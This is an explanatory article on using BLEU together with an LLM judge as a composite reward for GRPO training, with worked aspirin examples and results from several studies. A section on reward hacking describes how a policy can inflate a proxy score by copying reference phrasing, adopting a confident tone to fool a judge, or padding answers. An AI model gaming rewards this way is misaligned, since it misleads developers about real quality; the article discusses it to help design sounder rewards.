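# Combining an LLM judge with BLEU as a reward in reinforcement learning

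## What BLEU and an LLM judge measure, and how training uses their scores

In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly generates several outputs, a scoring function assigns each one a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a short program can often compute the reward by checking the answer or running the code. Such checks are rarely possible for translations, summaries and advice to patients, because two good answers may share almost no words. Developers who want to train on these tasks need an inexpensive substitute for a human reader.

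BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) is a formula for evaluating machine translation that Kishore Papineni and colleagues published in 2002. It measures how many short word sequences in an output also occur in a reference, a text by a person or a model that developers treat as a good answer. An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer prompts to score or compare outputs. A developer can also add the two scores into a composite reward. This is appealing because a judge can credit a correct paraphrase, which BLEU often cannot, while BLEU, as a fixed formula, does not reward phrasing for being persuasive. Whether the sum keeps these strengths depends on how each score is produced and how the training algorithm uses it.

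In *TensorBLEU*, Filipek (2025) traces training on BLEU to 2015 work by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning, which needs only the score, because BLEU is not differentiable. No gradient runs from the score back to the model's parameters, so ordinary training cannot improve BLEU directly.

### How BLEU arrives at a number

BLEU counts matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. The precision p_n is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a limit called clipping. *BLEU Score*, a module of the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK) by Lee, Li and colleagues, shows why this is needed with an output that is just the word "the" seven times. No reference in the example contains "the" more than twice, so p_1 is 2/7. Without clipping, it would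 be 7/7.

The four precisions go into a geometric mean, and a brevity penalty, BP, then lowers the score of an output that is shorter than the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a policy could get a perfect score by writing only four consecutive words of the reference. Overlong outputs need no separate penalty because each extra unmatched word lowers the precisions.

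BLEU can give a high score to an output that advises the opposite of the reference. Suppose the reference is "The patient should not take aspirin before surgery", and the policy writes output A, "The patient should take aspirin before surgery". All seven words of A occur in the reference, as do five of its six two-word sequences, three of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these four precisions is 0.595. Because A has seven words and the reference has eight, BLEU applies a brevity penalty of 0.867, which lowers the score to 0.515.

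Output B is "Avoid aspirin ahead of the operation". It is correct, but the only word it shares with the reference is "aspirin" (and "the", if case is ignored). No two-word sequence matches, so p_2 is zero, which makes the product and therefore BLEU zero. BLEU does not measure meaning, so leaving out "not" removes only a few matching n-grams, while a complete rewording removes nearly all of them.

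The zero arises partly because BLEU was applied to one sentence at a time. Papineni's formula was meant for whole documents, where some four-word sequence nearly always matches. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the matches and totals over all outputs before taking the mean. Pooling A and B gives precisions of 8/13, 5/11, 3/9 and 1/7, none of them zero, and a score of 0.27. But a pooled score doesn't show which output reinforcement learning should encourage. Filipek describes a score for the whole batch as only a weak, averaged signal. BLEU as a reward therefore means sentence-level BLEU, with one score per output, even when the output is several paragraphs long.

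Sentence-level BLEU needs smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive ones. Output B scores far below A under each of three smoothing methods. The default in the common tool sacrebleu's *bleu.py* is an exponential method, which changes the first zero count to 1/2, the next to 1/4 and the next to 1/8, and gives B a score of 0.058. Replacing every zero with 0.1 gives B 0.029. Adding one to the match and total counts for the longer n-grams gives B 0.138 and raises A to 0.599.

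*A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) tested how well BLEU agreed with human judgments of translations into English under seven smoothing methods. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that the metric and the human judges rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Tau was 0.165 without smoothing and 0.236 with the best method, which means that agreement rose from about 58% of pairs to about 62%, where chance would give 50%. Even with smoothing, BLEU was not a good measure of the quality of single sentences, though the translations came from systems of 2012 and 2013 and modern outputs may behave differently. When Chen and Cherry used the same scores to tune translation systems, the choice of smoothing method made little consistent difference.

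BLEU also depends on the rules software uses to split text into words, or tokens, before counting them. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one German-to-English system under several common rules and got results from 31.2 to 33.0, on a scale of 0 to 100. Differences of that size matter a great deal when comparing published papers, but less within a training run that uses the same rule throughout. A bad choice of rule can still ruin the reward. For example, sacrebleu's default tokenizer relies largely on spaces and punctuation, so Chinese text, which has no spaces between words, needs a different one.

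Filipek computes BLEU on the policy's token IDs, without converting them back into text. For a batch of 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens each, this took 19 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, while NLTK took 764 milliseconds on a CPU. NLTK processes the outputs one at a time, so it is a slow baseline. Filipek recommends the token version only for training, and sacrebleu for any published score.

BLEU accepts more wordings when it has more references, because an n-gram earns credit if it occurs in any of them. Adding "Avoid aspirin before the operation" as a second reference raises B's smoothed score from 0.058 to 0.23 and leaves A's at 0.515. Part of B's rise comes from the brevity penalty, which uses the reference closest in length. Post shows the same effect on a real English-to-Finnish system, which scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Each reference takes work to write or generate,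 though, and no realistic number of them covers every correct wording.

The last convention is the scale. NLTK reports BLEU from 0 to 1 and sacrebleu from 0 to 100, so output A scores 0.515 in one and 51.5 in the other. The difference matters when BLEU is added to a judge's score.

### What a judge returns, and how other scorers differ

Developers also have to turn the judge's assessment into a number, which they can do in several ways. The simplest is a binary verdict, where the developer prompts the judge to say whether the output is acceptable and counts the answer as 1 or 0. The judge can also rate the output on a scale, say from 1 to 5, which separates passable answers from excellent ones but leaves the meaning of a 4 up to the judge. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs. This doesn't give either output its own score, so the developer has to derive one,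 for example the share of comparisons that an output wins against the others. Comparing all pairs among eight outputs takes 28 calls to the judge.

A rubric breaks the question into separate criteria, each with a weight. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. A prompted judge reads the question, the output and one criterion, and answers True or False. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the output meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. For the aspirin sentence, a rubric might give 5 for telling the patient to avoid aspirin, 2 for saying that this applies before surgery, and −3 for adding unrequested advice. Output A would earn 2/7, or 0.29, and output B would earn 7/7. This takes one call per criterion per output, so ten criteria and eight outputs require 80 calls for a single prompt.

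All of these judges can work with or without a reference. A judge that has the reference in its prompt can compare A with it and catch the missing "not". Without the reference, the judge must rely on what it learned in training about whether aspirin before surgery is a good idea. Judges can err in either case, and a policy can learn to exploit some of their errors.

Studies of composite rewards often use a reward model instead of a prompted judge, and the differences between the two affect how far the results apply to prompted judges. A reward model is a language model trained on preference pairs, which are pairs of outputs where a person or an LLM judge has marked one as better. It gives each output a single number and usually needs no reference. Unlike a prompted judge, it has no written instructions to edit, so developers have to retrain it to change how it scores outputs. *BLEUBERI* (Chang,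 Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares BLEU with two reward models, of 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, and reports that BLEU scored outputs up to 48 times faster than the smaller one.

Some metrics are designed specifically for translation. COMETKiwi, for example, is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It reads the source sentence and the translation, without a reference, and predicts how a human would rate the translation. Because it is trained only on translation, it is of little use for scoring summaries or medical answers.

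Like BLEU, an embedding similarity such as BERTScore compares the output with a reference, but it compares vectors that represent words in their context, so "operation" can earn credit for "surgery". Output B would probably do better on it than on BLEU. Output A, which lacks only one word of the reference, would probably still do well. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) introduced a software library that accepts n-gram scores, embedding similarities and preference models as rewards. The training algorithm can use any of these because each supplies a number per output.

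### One step of training

Many recent projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for a model specialised in mathematics. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward for each prompt, so that they can tell whether an output did better or worse than expected. GRPO instead samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library divides the method into generating outputs, computing advantages, estimating how far the policy has drifted, and computing the loss.

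For a prompt with G outputs and rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where μ_r is the mean of the G rewards and σ_r is their standard deviation, also written std. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If all outputs have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing.

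*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra emphasis to prompts whose outputs are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. With a binary judge and eight outputs, a single True has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each True when four of the eight are True. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division for this reason.

Training then updates the policy to raise the probability of every token in outputs with positive advantages and lower it in the others. Clipping (unrelated to the clipping in BLEU) limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. Standard GRPO gives all tokens of an output the same advantage. If output A has a negative advantage, the update lowers the probability of correct tokens such as "patient" and "surgery" along with that of the token that appears where "not" should be.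 Zhang and colleagues object to this and propose using the judge's internal gradients to distribute the reward among the tokens that contributed to it.

Many versions also penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. Papers call the starting model the "reference model" or "reference policy", which is unrelated to the reference text in BLEU. Using a sentiment classifier as the reward, Ramamurthy and colleagues found that a policy trained without the penalty easily reached high reward, but its text became less natural. The models in that experiment were small and old by present standards. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) observes that in practice many GRPO implementations drop the penalty, so keeping the policy's text sensible depends more on the reward.

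### Adding the scores

The basic composite reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_J \cdot \text{judge} + w_B \cdot \text{BLEU}$$

The coefficients w_J and w_B are the nominal weights. The sum is easy to set up in standard software. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, for example, accepts a list of reward functions, calls each one on every output and adds the results. Chang and colleagues put BLEU and a reward model's score on a common scale and averaged them, but they used the average to predict which of two answers people prefer, not to train a policy.

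A group of four outputs can illustrate the effect of the weights: A and B from above, an exact copy of the reference, and "Take aspirin with food", which is wrong and short. In this example, a binary judge scores all four correctly, and BLEU is on the 0–1 scale with exponential smoothing. The standard deviation formula divides by the group's size, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025).

| Output | Judge | BLEU | Advantage, w_J = 0.5, w_B = 0.5 | Advantage, w_J = 0.3, w_B = 0.7 |
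|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 1 | 1.000 | +1.51 | +1.61 |
| B: Avoid aspirin ahead of the operation | 1 | 0.058 | +0.21 | −0.27 |
| A: The patient should take aspirin before surgery | 0 | 0.515 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| Take aspirin with food | 0 | 0.059 | −1.17 | −1.13 |

With equal weights the order is sensible, though the copy gets seven times the advantage of an equally correct paraphrase (B). With a weight of 0.7 on BLEU, B has a negative advantage and ranks below the sentence that reverses the advice (A). If the weights add up to 1, B falls below the group's average once the BLEU weight, w_B, passes about 0.59, and below A once it passes about 0.69. These thresholds apply only to this group, because they depend on the other outputs in it and on the scale and spread of each score. BLEU also scores "Take aspirin with food" slightly above B. Chen and Cherry warned of this effect.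 Short outputs have few n-grams, so the small counts that smoothing adds have more influence on their scores.

Only the ratio of the weights matters here, because doubling both would double every reward and the standard deviation, leaving the advantages unchanged. The ratio sets how much overlap with the reference makes up for a given drop in the judge's score. Developers include BLEU because they do not trust the judge completely; if the judge were always right, w_B could be zero.

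The distrust concerns reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes this as a policy doing well on a proxy reward but not on the true one. Here the proxy is the composite score, and the true reward is the quality a careful human reader would find. A policy could hack BLEU by reproducing phrases likely to be in the reference, whether or not they add up to the right meaning. It could hack a judge with a confident tone or anything else the judge mistakes for quality. Mixing the scores can help because a text that hacks one may do badly on the other. For example, a fluent paragraph that scores well with the judge but has nothing to do with the reference gets a BLEU near zero. Mixing doesn't protect against every error, though. If the judge overlooks the missing "not" in output A and passes it, the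 equal-weights reward is 0.76 for A and 0.53 for B, so BLEU makes the judge's mistake worse.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a conflict. This result depends on the robot having only a few fixed plans to choose from. If policies can also choose at random, with any probabilities, Skalse and colleagues prove that every pair is hackable unless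 one reward is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Language models choose their words at random in this way, so probably no setting of w_J and w_B makes the composite reward unhackable by this definition.

The standard is strict. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that knowing a pair is hackable isn't enough to predict whether training will produce a good or bad policy. A conflict may exist only between policies that training never reaches. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which optimizing a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also expect the true reward to rise with the proxy at first, then collapse while the proxy keeps rising.

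Pan and colleagues also sorted flawed proxies into three types, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A misweighted proxy includes the right components but gives them the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological error measures a different concept from the intended one, and a proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too narrow a range of cases. Choosing w_J and w_B well can correct misweighting. BLEU measures shared wording instead of shared meaning, which looks more like an ontological error, so a smaller w_B reduces the damage without removing the cause.

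## Deciding whether BLEU belongs in the reward

A developer who has a judge can leave BLEU out. The case for including it is stronger when the training prompts have good references, few differently worded outputs would be right, and exact wording matters to the people who will use the output. Translating a medicine label meets all three conditions, because professional translations exist, the acceptable ones resemble each other, and a wrong dose can do harm. For advice on how to console a friend, a reference is only one of thousands of good answers, and a BLEU reward would push the policy towards that one.

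### Which errors lower BLEU and which do not

BLEU is low for an output that omits half the content, drifts off the subject or runs three paragraphs too long. Formatting also affects the score, because headings and brackets are part of the text. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, with the answer in both Ukrainian and English. The answer that had a heading for each language and gave the value as "6.1 (billion)" scored 0.18, and the other answer scored 0.10.

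The best argument for pairing BLEU with a neural scorer is that the neural scorer may miss wrong names and numbers. Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, note that neural translation metrics agree better with human ratings overall but are sometimes unreliable at detecting a changed name or number. BLEU and chrF, a similar score that counts matching runs of characters, are sensitive to such changes. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) altered numbers, names and random nouns in translations and compared the effects on the scores. The neural metric COMET reacted much less to a changed number or name than to a changed noun, while BLEU and a variant of chrF did the reverse. Both studies concern translation metrics of their time, not prompted LLM judges. A current LLM judge with the reference in its prompt may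 well notice a wrong number, and BLEU would then add less.

BLEU also gives numbers no extra weight. The 2022 experiment compared each translation with many sampled ones, which probably agreed on names and numbers more often than on nouns. With a single reference, the penalty for a wrong word depends only on how many n-grams it breaks. If the reference is "Take two tablets of the medicine every morning with water", changing "two" to "ten" multiplies the dose by five but gives a BLEU of 0.78, while the harmless change of "medicine" to "drug" gives 0.66. The second score is lower because "medicine" is in the middle of the sentence and belongs to more n-grams than "two", which is near the start.

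Experiments on real translations show the same insensitivity to meaning. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) compared errors that reverse the sentiment of a text with harmless ones, and found that their average scores differed by at most three points out of 100 on any of the three metrics. Negation, the problem in the aspirin example, is a known weakness. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) ranked translation systems by three automatic metrics and by human ratings, separately for sentences with and without negation. In most language pairs, the metric rankings matched the human rankings less closely, or only slightly more closely, when negation was present, and BLEU was the least suitable of the three metrics.

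Paraphrase poses the opposite problem, because the wording changes while the meaning stays the same. On a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) reports a correlation with the human ratings of 0.31 for BLEU and 0.92 for a neural model trained to judge similarity. The same problem occurs in mathematics, where "x = 1/2" and "x = 0.5" are the same answer written differently. When Chang and colleagues compared BLEU with human preferences on 18,219 pairs of chatbot answers, it performed best relative to the reward models in writing and code, and poorly in mathematics and reasoning. A developer can usually check a final mathematical answer with a program instead.

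BLEU becomes less informative as a task allows more varied outputs, and peer reviews of scientific papers can vary a great deal. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared reviews by five models with reviews by human experts. GPT-5.2 had the lowest BLEU, 0.008, but the highest score from a neural network that rates how well two texts match in meaning. A much smaller open model not trained for the task had the highest BLEU, 0.018. When scores are this low, differences in BLEU between a policy's outputs come mostly from chance matches. Su and colleagues left BLEU out of their reward and used a reward model that compares the output with the human review, along with checks on format, searches and citations.

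### Training on BLEU alone

These weaknesses gave BLEU a poor reputation as a reward long before GRPO. Chang and colleagues recount that earlier researchers who trained translation models on BLEU ran into noisy gradient estimates, unstable training and declining text quality. They also cite work in which n-gram scores correlated poorly with human judgments of translations, summaries and code. Some researchers tried to improve the signal by scoring partial outputs with BLEU during generation, but according to *RIVAL* (2025), these scores still miss subtle differences in meaning.

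*BLEUBERI* is the strongest evidence in the other direction. Chang and colleagues began with 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. They left out ties and very short or very long answers, and 889 prompts remained after some models refused to write references. With references from five language models, the answer with the higher BLEU was the one the user had preferred in 74.2% of pairs.

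The paper reports the agreement of its 27-billion-parameter reward model as 75.6% in the introduction but 77.6% in the section on the experiment, which also gives 76.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Both figures for the larger model remain in the October 2025 version, which Chang and colleagues prepared for NeurIPS. The 77.6% figure is more likely to be right because it appears with the details of the experiment, but BLEU trails the larger model by only 1.4 or 3.4 points, depending on the figure. With 889 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about three points.

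A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the users on 65.1% of pairs, which makes it a better baseline than a coin toss at 50%. BLEU beat this rule by nine points, but its advantage depended on the quality of the references. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72%. With one from a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, it was 60.9%, worse than the length rule. A strong model could also write unsuitable references. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, and agreement fell to 69.5%.

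A developer can run this test before training with only a few hundred ranked pairs from the actual task. If BLEU against the available references does no better than the length rule on those pairs, it is unlikely to improve the reward.

Agreement on finished answers doesn't guarantee that training will work, so Chang and colleagues also trained models with GRPO. They started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, each with one reference. People wrote 45% of the references, and language models wrote the rest. For training, they chose the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's outputs had the lowest BLEU. They trained one policy on BLEU, one on the 8-billion-parameter reward model and one with SFT on the references. None of the rewards used a prompted judge, but one (GPT-4.1 mini) scored the trained policies on four instruction-following benchmarks. The table shows the average scores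 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT, one pass | SFT, as many steps as GRPO | GRPO on reward model | GRPO on BLEU | Developer's own tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 40.1 |

Training on BLEU improved all three models. The resulting scores were within about two and a half points of those from training on the reward model, and slightly higher on Llama. Training on random rewards brought the 7B Qwen model to only 35.3 and lowered the 3B model to 25.8, so GRPO alone doesn't explain the gain. Using a single reference didn't ruin open-ended writing either. On the creative tasks of one benchmark, the 7B policy scored 66.7 after training on BLEU and 67.2 after training on the reward model.

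When Chang and colleagues ran SFT for as many steps as GRPO, SFT beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. They added this comparison because one pass of SFT involves far fewer updates than GRPO on the same prompts. SFT uses the same references and doesn't have to generate eight outputs per prompt, so a developer with good references should try it first and use BLEU only if it improves on SFT. Running SFT before GRPO is not a safe default. SFT prepared the Llama model for GRPO, but the Qwen models did worse with SFT first than with GRPO alone.

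Results with BLEU also depended on the choice of prompts and references. In smaller runs on 1,000 prompts, the 7B model reached 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, compared with 34.3 before training. The reward model did about as well whichever scorer had picked the hard prompts. When references from Claude or OpenAI's o4-mini replaced the original ones, BLEU training reached 42 to 43, but with references from Gemini it reached only 34.6. Length probably explains much of this, since Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens and the policy could write at most 512. Using five references at once gave 44.2, no better than a single good reference, although more references had improved BLEU's agreement with human preferences.

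Money is a smaller obstacle than quality. References for all 50,000 prompts cost $237 from Claude and $23 from DeepSeek.

### Factual accuracy and human readers

A reward that only counts matching words might produce fluent falsehoods. Chang and colleagues tested this with VeriScore, which uses one language model to split an answer into claims and another to check each claim against web search results. The score depends on the share of claims that are supported and on whether the answer makes enough claims.

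| Question set | SFT | GRPO on reward model | GRPO on BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (200 questions) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (100) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (100) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

Judged only by the share of claims that were supported, the BLEU-trained policy did best on all three sets. On FreshQA its share was 63.9%, compared with 56.0% for the policy trained on the reward model, whose answers were nearly twice as long. This is probably because names, dates and figures that match the reference raise BLEU, while elaborations that the reference lacks lower its n-gram precision.

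The differences on the other two sets are only a few points, and VeriScore, the tool used to check claims, makes mistakes. When asked about the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained policy named Kane Tanaka and added that she was alive in October 2023. VeriScore accepted the claim that she is the oldest living person but rejected the claim that she was still alive. It also doesn't check whether an answer addresses the question.

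Two human annotators compared 120 pairs of outputs from the 7B policies, one trained on BLEU and the other on the reward model, without knowing which was which. Chang and colleagues conclude that the outputs were equally good, but the evidence for this is thin. Both annotators were co-authors, though they had not set up the task or seen any outputs before. The reported rates count ties in BLEU's favor. One annotator found the BLEU output at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%, so the second annotator preferred the reward model's policy in 47.5%. If that annotator called more than 5% of the pairs a tie, the BLEU-trained policy lost more comparisons than it won. The annotators also agreed only moderately. On the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference, Cohen's kappa was 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

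The test can rule out the collapse in quality that reward hacking of BLEU would have caused, but it is too small to show that BLEU is as good as the reward model.

### Averaging BLEU with a reward model

The result closest to a composite reward comes from the same Chatbot Arena pairs. Chang and colleagues standardized BLEU and the reward model's score (subtracting each score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) and averaged them. With a single reference from Claude, the average agreed with the users more often than either score alone. Their errors must therefore partly differ, which is the main argument for combining the two scores.

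They used the average mainly to predict preferences, but an appendix also reports one policy that they trained on it. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, the 7B Qwen model scored as follows:

| Reward | MT-Bench | ArenaHard v1 | ArenaHard v2 | WildBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 73.0 | 30.9 | 13.3 | 64.0 | 45.3 |
| Reward model | 72.6 | 28.5 | 11.8 | 63.7 | 44.1 |
| Average of both | 74.0 | 26.4 | 11.3 | 63.9 | 43.9 |

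The policy trained with the combined reward scored best on one benchmark, worst on two, and overall slightly below the policies trained with either component alone. The ranking may be noise, since there is only one reported score per reward and the gaps are one or two points. BLEU also had an advantage because it was used to select the prompts. Still, the combined reward's better agreement with human preferences did not produce a better policy.

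One possible reason is that the two tests compare different kinds of outputs. Chatbot Arena users compared answers from two different models, which can differ a great deal in quality. GRPO compares eight outputs of one policy for the same prompt, and these may differ mainly in phrasing, where BLEU is least informative. A developer who tests a composite reward before training should therefore use human-ranked groups of outputs from the policy itself, as well as pairs from different models.

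This result comes from a reward model and may not carry over to a prompted judge. A judge that reads the reference already has the information BLEU uses, so its mistakes might overlap with BLEU's more than a reward model's do.

### Long answers and weaker references

A study from the same university, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025), is much less favorable to overlap rewards. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen models on questions that call for long answers. They did not test BLEU. Their overlap reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They compared it with BERTScore, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model that does not use a reference, and with their own PrefBERT. PrefBERT is a small network of 150 million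 parameters that predicts a quality rating from the reference and the output, and it was trained on 19,000 examples rated from 1 to 5.

An earlier draft, *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization* by Liang, Li and colleagues, illustrates the complaint about ROUGE-L. A prompt asked for a 66-word appeal to sign a petition to save the television series *The Exorcist*. One model wrote 688 words on why a work of fiction cannot be saved, which people rated 1 out of 5. Another wrote a suitable 58-word appeal, which they rated 4. The two answers scored 0.06 and 0.08 on ROUGE-L, and 0.45 and 0.82 on PrefBERT.

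After training, Li and colleagues had GPT-4, as a prompted judge, rate the policies' answers from 1 to 5, and had people rate a sample of 150 prompts on the same scale. These are the overall ratings for the 3B model:

| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
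| Reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the model trained with ROUGE-L below the starting model and the one trained with PrefBERT far above it. Human annotators rated both above the starting model, with averages only 0.05 apart. However, PrefBERT's reported average is inconsistent with its ratings on the three question sets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), because it is lower than all of them. Each set had 50 prompts, and weighting them equally would give averages of 3.55 for PrefBERT and 3.20 for ROUGE-L. The four annotators also co-wrote the study. PrefBERT was probably the better reward, but it is unclear by how much.

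Li and colleagues suspect that ROUGE-L gave too weak a signal, since the average reward rose by only 0.05 during training. GRPO compensates for small differences in reward by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but this enlarges differences caused by chance matches just as much. The ROUGE-L policy tended towards generic text. When asked to categorize three AI technologies, it defined each of them instead. It also repeated itself about twice as often as the starting model.

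Besides using different metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L, the two studies differ in their starting models and references. Chang and colleagues started from models with little or no training in following instructions, and even their best policies remained below the developers' own tuned versions. Li and colleagues started from such tuned versions, which a crude reward was less able to improve and could more easily damage. They also used weaker references. One set came from an older OpenAI model and another from Reddit answers, which they describe as casual and possibly low in quality or wrong. SFT, which trains the model to imitate these references, received a human rating of 1.93, far below that of the model rewarded for overlap with them through ROUGE-L.

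The results in the reward model's row are the best argument for keeping some comparison with a reference. That policy learned to use all the space available, writing 710 words per answer. GPT-4 rated it highest, but people rated it second lowest. BLEU would have penalized the length, but nothing in this policy's reward did. PrefBERT also uses the reference, and it avoided the problem while giving better credit for paraphrases, so a developer with enough rated examples could use it instead of BLEU for this purpose.

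### Tasks where the wording is narrower

Answers in speech translation and short spoken question answering can vary less in wording than essays can. Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, trained two IBM models that take in speech and write text. The GRPO reward was BLEU alone. The researchers tuned both SFT and GRPO and compared the best version of each. BLEU scores in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100.

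| Task | Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO on BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a recording | 2B | 27.7 | 40.9 | 44.9 |
| Questions about a recording | 8B | 17.9 | 42.3 | 46.4 |
| English speech to German text | 2B | 29.1 | 30.5 | 31.5 |
| English speech to German text | 8B | 32.5 | 31.6 | 35.1 |

GRPO beat SFT on BLEU every time, even where SFT had made the model worse. But the GRPO models were trained on BLEU, and Elmakies and colleagues didn't use human readers or an LLM judge. The other metrics they report also compare the output with the reference. BERTScore, which depends least on matching words, was only 0.3 to 0.9 points higher with GRPO than with SFT.

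They also trained the 2B model on other overlap scores in place of BLEU. Each reward produced the best result on its own metric, but usually worse results on others. Training on BLEU gave the best average over six metrics, 65.8 compared with 63.9 for the runner-up, METEOR, which also matches words with a reference. The six metrics include BLEU itself, and without it the lead shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.8.

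Training with a BLEU reward diverged without the KL penalty, especially on larger datasets, so the reward alone did not keep the policy's text sensible. In preliminary experiments on transcription, where only one output is right, GRPO brought only minor improvements. BLEU seems most useful when several outputs are acceptable but most of them share phrases with the reference.

Some translation tasks depend on the exact choice of word. Valencian, a variety of Catalan, differs from the standard written form in many common words, such as the possessive *seua* for *seva*. In *Enhancing LLM Translation Performance for Spanish–Valencian through Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Guerrero Castelló (2026) used SFT on 50,000 sentence pairs to raise a translation model's share of Valencian forms from 3.2% to 41.0%, as measured on 35 pairs of contrasting words.

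Guerrero Castelló then trained the SFT model further with GRPO, using two different composite rewards. Both included chrF, a character-based score, where another developer might have used BLEU. The first added a classifier's estimate of how likely the translation was to be human, with a weight that rose from 0 to at most 0.3. The second weighted chrF at 0.5, COMET at 0.3 and vocabulary diversity at 0.2, and subtracted a penalty for copying the Spanish source.

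| Training | BLEU | Share of Valencian forms |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 41.0% |
| SFT, then chrF and classifier | 56.9 | 15.9% |
| SFT, then chrF, COMET and vocabulary | 62.2 | 36.2% |

The classifier learned what natural text looks like only from standard Catalan, so it gave Valencian forms lower scores. After training with it, the model used *seua* in 45% of cases instead of 100%, and stopped using *xicotet* ("small"). The two runs are not directly comparable, because the run with the classifier used half as many sentences and half as many steps. But the loss of specific Valencian words fits the classifier's bias too well to be caused by shorter training.

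The classifier was not an LLM judge, but a judge trained on far more standard Catalan than Valencian could have the same bias, and its fluent explanations would make the bias harder to notice. Scoring against a Valencian reference counteracts this bias. chrF does so only weakly, because *seva* and *seua* differ by one letter. BLEU would probably have a stronger effect, because a wrong word in the middle of a sentence breaks one single-word match and up to nine longer ones. Guerrero Castelló did not try BLEU as a reward. Neither of the rewards tried produced as many Valencian forms as SFT had, so for word forms alone, the references helped more as training examples than as part of a reward.

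## Choosing the judge and knowing how it fails

Unlike BLEU, an LLM judge can credit a correct paraphrase, detect a missing "not" and score an output that has no reference. How reliably it does so depends on what the developer puts in the prompt and what kind of answer the judge has to give.

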